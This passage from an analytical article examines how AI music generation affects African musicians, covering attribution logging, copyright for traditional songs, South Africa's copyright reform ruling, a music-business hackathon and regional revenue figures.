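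Symphonic, a distributor for independent musicians, lets its clients opt in to AI revenue that Sureel tracks, according to the company press release *Sureel AI and Symphonic Distribution Unlock "Fair AI" Licensing Revenue* (WebWire). In November Symphonic also made a licensing deal with the AI company Sonilo that promises artists compensation for training, but Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) says questions remain about royalties and consent.

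### Recording what goes in

The South Korean company Neutune avoids much of the guesswork by logging every recording that users give its generator, MixAudio, which takes recordings instead of text prompts. A user chooses a reference recording for each instrumental part and can add a mix of existing parts for the new music to fit.

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Neutune and a Korean university, tests whether those recordings shape the result. When the researchers replaced the reference recording, the new part's timbre became less similar to the original reference (falling from 0.92 to 0.64) and more similar to the replacement (rising from 0.63 to 0.89). Replacing the background mix changed the harmony but barely affected the timbre. Neutune therefore credits the performance on the reference recording separately from the composition in the background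 mix. That could suit a nyatiti player whose sound a producer uses in someone else's song.

The model could still copy a training song that isn't in the log. Listeners checked 59 generated parts that Neutune's matching software had flagged and found one substantial copy of a song whose owner wasn't listed in the log.

Neutune's chief executive, Lee Jong-pil, told Pyo (2026), in *[INTERVIEW] Korean startup targets 'legal AI music' via copyright tracking* that attribution technology is ready and that consent and licensing remain unresolved. But the company's own paper describes estimates of training influence as too unreliable for royalties, and its evidence for a working system concerns logged inputs.

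A log could work for a small African archive that controls both its recordings and the software that uses them, possibly including Heritage in Code. But a log doesn't measure what the model learned in training, so musicians whose recordings are only in the training data would need a separate payment. A log also can't help musicians whose songs Suno has already copied, because Suno's users can make a song from a text prompt without choosing any recording.

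## Ownership and income: the roundtable and the October 2026 hackathon

Even perfect attribution would do little for musicians who have no legal claim to the music it traces. This problem came up in a roundtable on creative sovereignty at the April showcase. The panelists all wanted Africans to have more control over African music in AI, but each saw a different obstacle.

Thando Makhunga, who runs the publisher Downtown Music Publishing Africa and chairs the Music Publishing Association of South Africa, said ownership of traditional and indigenous work had long been a problem for the industry, according to Wits University. She said the slow pace of regulators was probably the biggest challenge. Ninel Musson, founder of the record label Vth Season, was more concerned about distribution. She said most of the platforms are not African, which makes it harder for Africans to control indigenous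 music and earn from it. Nick Argyros, who heads three technology companies, wanted African businesses and programmers to build the "foundational layer" of AI themselves. Martha Huro, a member of the pilot's selection panel, was the most relaxed, saying that Africa was still catching up with streaming and would figure out AI too.

These positions are not easy to combine. A publisher gains if every AI developer needs a licence for every song, but the kind of start-up Argyros wants would have to pay for those licences before it had any income, whereas Suno copied first and raised money afterwards. Even if an African company built a good music generator, its users would still release their songs on the foreign platforms that worry Musson.

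Streaming is also a questionable basis for Huro's optimism. It has brought African musicians new income, but largely on terms that foreign companies set, which is Musson's complaint. Publishing has the same problem, since Makhunga's company is a subsidiary of the American firm Downtown Music Holdings.

Goldstuck wanted musicians to become activists, petitioning for creative rights and pressing governments to fund music technology. This relies on the governments Makhunga finds slow, though funding could come sooner than legal reform, since a grant programme needs only a budget and a new copyright law can take a decade.

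### Songs without an author

Copyright in a song normally requires an author, and the song must have been written down or recorded. In South Africa, copyright lasts for the author's life plus 50 years, according to Adams & Adams' *Constitutional Court Delivers Landmark but Incomplete Copyright Ruling* (2026).

A Kikuyu ceremonial song may have had dozens of unknown authors over several generations. Copyright law generally treats the song as free for anyone to use, because there is no known date of death from which to count the 50-year copyright term. But a producer who writes a new arrangement can own the copyright in that arrangement.

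A collector can end up in a similar position. Dugeri's *The Cannibalization of Culture* describes Laura Boulton, who recorded indigenous songs in Africa in 1929 and eventually had about 30,000 recordings from around the world. She licensed them to commercial labels until 1986 without getting the necessary rights from the singers.

AI widens the gap, because copyright protects a particular melody or lyric but not a style. A generator could learn from a hundred ceremonial songs and produce a new one that copies none of them closely enough to infringe. The community's best argument would then be that the developer copied the recordings for training, but the rights in those recordings may belong to a collector or an archive.

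### What happened to "Mbube"

The Zulu singer Solomon Linda recorded "Mbube" in Johannesburg in 1939, basing it on boyhood encounters with lions while herding cattle. The American folk group The Weavers turned it into "Wimoweh", and The Tokens topped the US charts with another adaptation, "The Lion Sleeps Tonight". According to Dugeri, Linda received about two dollars for the rights.

"Mbube" had a known author and a recording, although people often cite the case as an example of how copyright fails traditional music. Linda lost the money because he had signed away his rights for almost nothing, and because the Americans treated his song as raw material. The Weavers' publisher credited "Wimoweh" to "Paul Campbell", an invented name it used for songs it regarded as traditional. The adapters then claimed copyright in their own versions.

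Linda died in 1962. Under an old British copyright law that had applied in South Africa, his rights reverted to his heirs in 1987, 25 years after his death. His family used this law to sue Disney, which had included the song in *The Lion King*. In 2006 the family reached a settlement with the song's American publisher that covered past uses and future royalties. By then, the South African copyright in "Mbube" had only until the end of 2012 to run.

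The family won because it could prove who wrote the song, when he died and who his heirs were. A community whose song has no known author could prove none of these things, so it would need a different kind of law.

Kenya's Protection of Traditional Knowledge and Cultural Expressions Act of 2016 gives communities rights in their traditional songs, requires users to get consent and sets no fixed term. That should suit the singers TIMah AI records much better than copyright does, if they can enforce it against a company that trains its models in California. Nigeria's Copyright Act of 2022 also protects folklore from commercial use, but the Nigerian Copyright Commission holds the power to give permission, so a government office could license the singers' songs. South Africa's Parliament passed a law on traditional works in 2013, but ten years later the government had not brought it into force.

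### South Africa's unfinished copyright reform

South Africa's Copyright Act of 1978 still applies. Parliament passed a Copyright Amendment Bill in 2019, but President Cyril Ramaphosa sent it back in 2020. Parliament passed a revised version in 2024, and Ramaphosa referred it to the Constitutional Court, which ruled on 26 June 2026. The rulings below are from the Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026).

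| Part of the Bill | What it would do | Ruling | Possible effect on music AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12A | Introduce fair use, judged case by case | Constitutional | Developers could argue that training is fair use |
| 12D(1)–(5) | Allow broad copying for education | Unconstitutional | None directly, but the defect holds up the whole Bill |
| 19C | Let libraries, archives and museums copy works for non-commercial purposes | Constitutional | Archives could copy fragile records, but not for a company's commercial generator |
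| 6A, 7A and 8A | Give authors and performers a share of royalties even after they sign away copyright | No decision, because the president hadn't raised the objection with Parliament first | Musicians might get a share when a label licenses their songs for AI |

The royalty provisions (Spoor & Fisher, 2026) could have helped Linda, who would have kept a share of the income after selling his rights. The Bill would also limit such sales to 25 years, so the rights would have returned to his family well before 1987.

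Neither the Act nor the Bill has an exception for text and data mining, which means copying large numbers of works for a computer to analyse. Adams & Adams argue that the ruling also prevents AI companies from relying on fair use for commercial training. The court said that the Bill's list of permitted purposes does not allow just any use, and that judges must consider whether a use replaces the original in the market. In the firm's view, a generator that copies songs in bulk and produces competing ones would fail that test.

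A South African court may well decide this way, but that is less certain than the firm suggests. Adams & Adams represented an outside party in the case and acknowledges that neither the Bill nor the judgment addresses generative AI. Whether a generated track replaces a real one depends on the evidence, and the record companies and Suno are still disputing this in the United States. The argument also doesn't cover tools whose output can't compete with songs, such as software for transcribing them.

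Others read the ruling differently. The Geneva Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Constitutional Court Judgement on the Copyright Amendment Bill in South Africa* (2026) emphasises that the court valued fair use for its flexibility and for protecting work that transforms its sources, which is the kind of argument an AI company would make. SAMRO (2026), the society that collects royalties for South African composers, still considers broad fair use a risk in a market full of "AI-powered content ecosystems". Its concern suggests that the ruling did not settle the matter.

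A strict South African law might do little to restrain Suno, because copyright law is national. If a company copies an amapiano song onto an American server, an American court will probably apply American law, but a start-up in Johannesburg that trains a model on the same song has to follow South African law. Strict rules could therefore hold back African developers more than their foreign competitors, unless the rules also cover foreign companies that sell services in South Africa.

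The Bill was still not law in October. *Blind SA Takes Minister to Court Over Access to World Libraries* (Broughton, 2026) reports that Blind SA, a disability organisation, is suing the trade minister, Parks Tau. Tau says South Africa can't join a treaty on books for blind readers until the Bill is in force. Blind SA wants Parliament to delete the five unconstitutional subsections and pass the rest, which would be quick but would leave AI training unaddressed. Adams & Adams would prefer Parliament to rethink the Bill for AI and study its economic effects first, which could take years.

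Kenya is also rewriting its copyright law. The Geneva Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Africa* finds the Copyright and Related Rights Bill of 2026 better for research and heritage institutions than the previous year's draft, but objects to some other changes. Nigeria's 2022 Act, which is newer than South Africa's, lists non-commercial research as an example of fair dealing. A university could try to rely on that to train a model, but a company selling songs would have a weaker case.

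### Rights societies and AI songs

South African institutions have been slow to make their own rules too. *AI music is here and the South African rulebook is blank* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that SAMRO sets no minimum for human input in a song and that the public broadcaster, the SABC, has no firm rules on AI-assisted music. A fair minimum would be hard to set, because a high one could exclude a songwriter who wrote the lyrics and picked the best of fifty generated versions. But without one, people can register songs they barely worked on and take a share of the money SAMRO would otherwise distribute to others.

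Olorunju (2026) argues more broadly in *Why South Africa needs a constitutional approach to AI regulation* that the country's wait-and-see approach to AI has left people exposed to bias, deepfakes and data theft. This supports the point Makhunga made about regulators seven months earlier.

Two other rights societies, CAPASSO and SAMPRA, arranged a conference on AI and copyright with the Academy of Sound Engineering in Johannesburg for 19 November (Whitehead, 2026, *South African Music Rights Bodies to Host AI and Copyright Conference*). CAPASSO licenses the copying of songs, and SAMPRA collects money for performers and labels when their recordings are played in public. An AI company would need rights in both songs and recordings, so a joint position would be useful. By early December, neither society appeared to have published any decisions from the conference.

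Musicians don't necessarily trust collecting societies to represent them. Scott (2026), in *Sign the Copyright Bill*, argues that musicians need the Bill because it would protect them from exploitation by these societies. If Scott is right, a society could negotiate an AI licence that brings in money musicians don't receive. Ramaphosa can't sign the Bill in its present form because of its education provisions.

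### The hackathon: early payment and rights registries

The project's next event, the AI & Music in Africa Business Hackathon, grew out of the pilot and took place from 13 to 17 October 2026, during the Fak'ugesi digital festival. Four teams of students, artists, technologists and people from the music industry worked on how musicians earn income and run and finance their businesses. Wits University reports that each team had a student from its new master's degree in financial technology.

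The winning team, Leadwood, proposed Sgubhu, a WhatsApp service that would advance South African artists money they are already owed. The software would analyse the invoices and royalty statements that artists sent in, and look for royalties that were unclaimed or held back by a society. The six team members shared a prize of R35,000, or about R5,800 each, compared with the R30,000 a month that a single musician received in the pilot.

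WhatsApp is a sensible choice for artists who do most of their business on a phone, though it adds another foreign platform to Musson's list. The finances look more difficult. Suppose, with invented figures, that a festival owes a singer R10,000, payable in three months, and Sgubhu pays her R9,500 now and keeps the other R500 as its fee. The fee is 5.3% of her advance for three months, or about 21% a year, which may be worth it if her rent is due. But if one festival in 20 never pays, the R9,500 Sgubhu loses on that invoice cancels the R500 it earns on each of the other 19. It would have nothing left to pay for staff or for the money it lends.

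Royalties would be riskier than invoices, because the amount depends on streams and airplay that the society hasn't finished counting. The service would also need a rule for who bears the loss when a payment doesn't arrive. If the singer has to repay the advance, Sgubhu takes less risk, but the advance is then a loan to her.

Early payment gives an artist money sooner but slightly less of it. Finding unclaimed royalties could increase what she earns, and may be the more valuable half of the idea. Mitchan Adams, a financial technology investor and one of the judges, thought Sgubhu made the most financial sense of the four pitches and could have a significant impact "if the team can make it work".

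Two of the other pitches dealt with rights. One was a central registry of verified rights, and the other was an app to simplify registration with royalty organisations. A South African who writes and records her own songs may need to register with SAMRO, CAPASSO and SAMPRA, so a single form for all three could save a lot of work and prevent mistakes.

A registry could help when an AI company owes money for a song but can't find the owner. To work for traditional music, it would need to accept a community as an owner and allow for disputes between villages that sing the same song. Verification would matter even more than it does now, because if an outsider registered a Kikuyu song as his own composition, every company that used the registry would pay him.

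In the fourth pitch, a team called Acacia proposed an app to introduce children to African music, an aim close to Bina.ai's.

The pilot's teams had mostly set out to record, teach or perform traditional music, so the hackathon was a clear shift towards paying musicians. The organisers had asked for business ideas and put a finance student in every team, so the shift doesn't show that musicians had lost interest in preservation. The two kinds of work also depend on each other. An archive can't pay its singers without a reliable record of who they are, and an early-payment service can't help a Baka singer who is owed no royalties.

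None of the four ideas is known to have become a working product. Musson, who was also a judge, thought some were robust enough to test in the market.

### What a $120 million market can bargain for

Recorded music earned $120 million in Sub-Saharan Africa in 2025, up 15.2% from 2024, according to Bizcommunity's *IFPI Global Music Report 2026* (2026), which reports figures from the recording industry's international trade body. South Africa accounted for 78.1% of that. Worldwide, the industry earned $31.7 billion.

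| Market | Revenue in 2025 | Share of world revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | $31.7 billion | 100% | 6.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $120 million | 0.38% | 15.2% |
| South Africa | about $94 million | 0.30% | 12.9% |
| Rest of Sub-Saharan Africa | about $26 million | 0.08% | about 24% |

The last row and the shares are calculated from IFPI's figures. Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and more than 40 other countries together earned about $26 million, or roughly two US cents per person. The region's revenue is growing more than twice as fast as the world's, but its growth slowed from 22.6% in 2024, according to Downtown Music Africa's *What Changed Between IFPI's 2025 and 2026 Global Music Reports* (2026). Music In Africa's *Sub-Saharan Africa music revenues rise 15% to $120M* attributes the growth to licensed streaming, investment by record companies and African artists' growing influence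 abroad.

Revenue this small gives African labels little bargaining power. If an AI company spent $100 million a year on licences and divided it among markets in proportion to their revenue, Sub-Saharan Africa would receive about $380,000, of which about $83,000 would go to countries other than South Africa. The company could leave the region out of its negotiations and still license more than 99% of the market. Investors valued Suno at about 20 times the region's annual revenue.

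But IFPI counts money where listeners spend it. When someone in London streams an amapiano song, the revenue counts as British, so $120 million understates what African music earns. Demand abroad is a better basis for bargaining, because a company that wants to let users in London make amapiano has a reason to license it. Much of the benefit could still go to the international record companies that release the biggest African stars' music.

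African labels would probably do better negotiating together than separately, because a company can easily do without one small catalogue but less easily without most of a popular genre. Even then, refusing a licence is a weak threat against a company that has already copied the songs, unless a court makes it pay or retrain its model without them.
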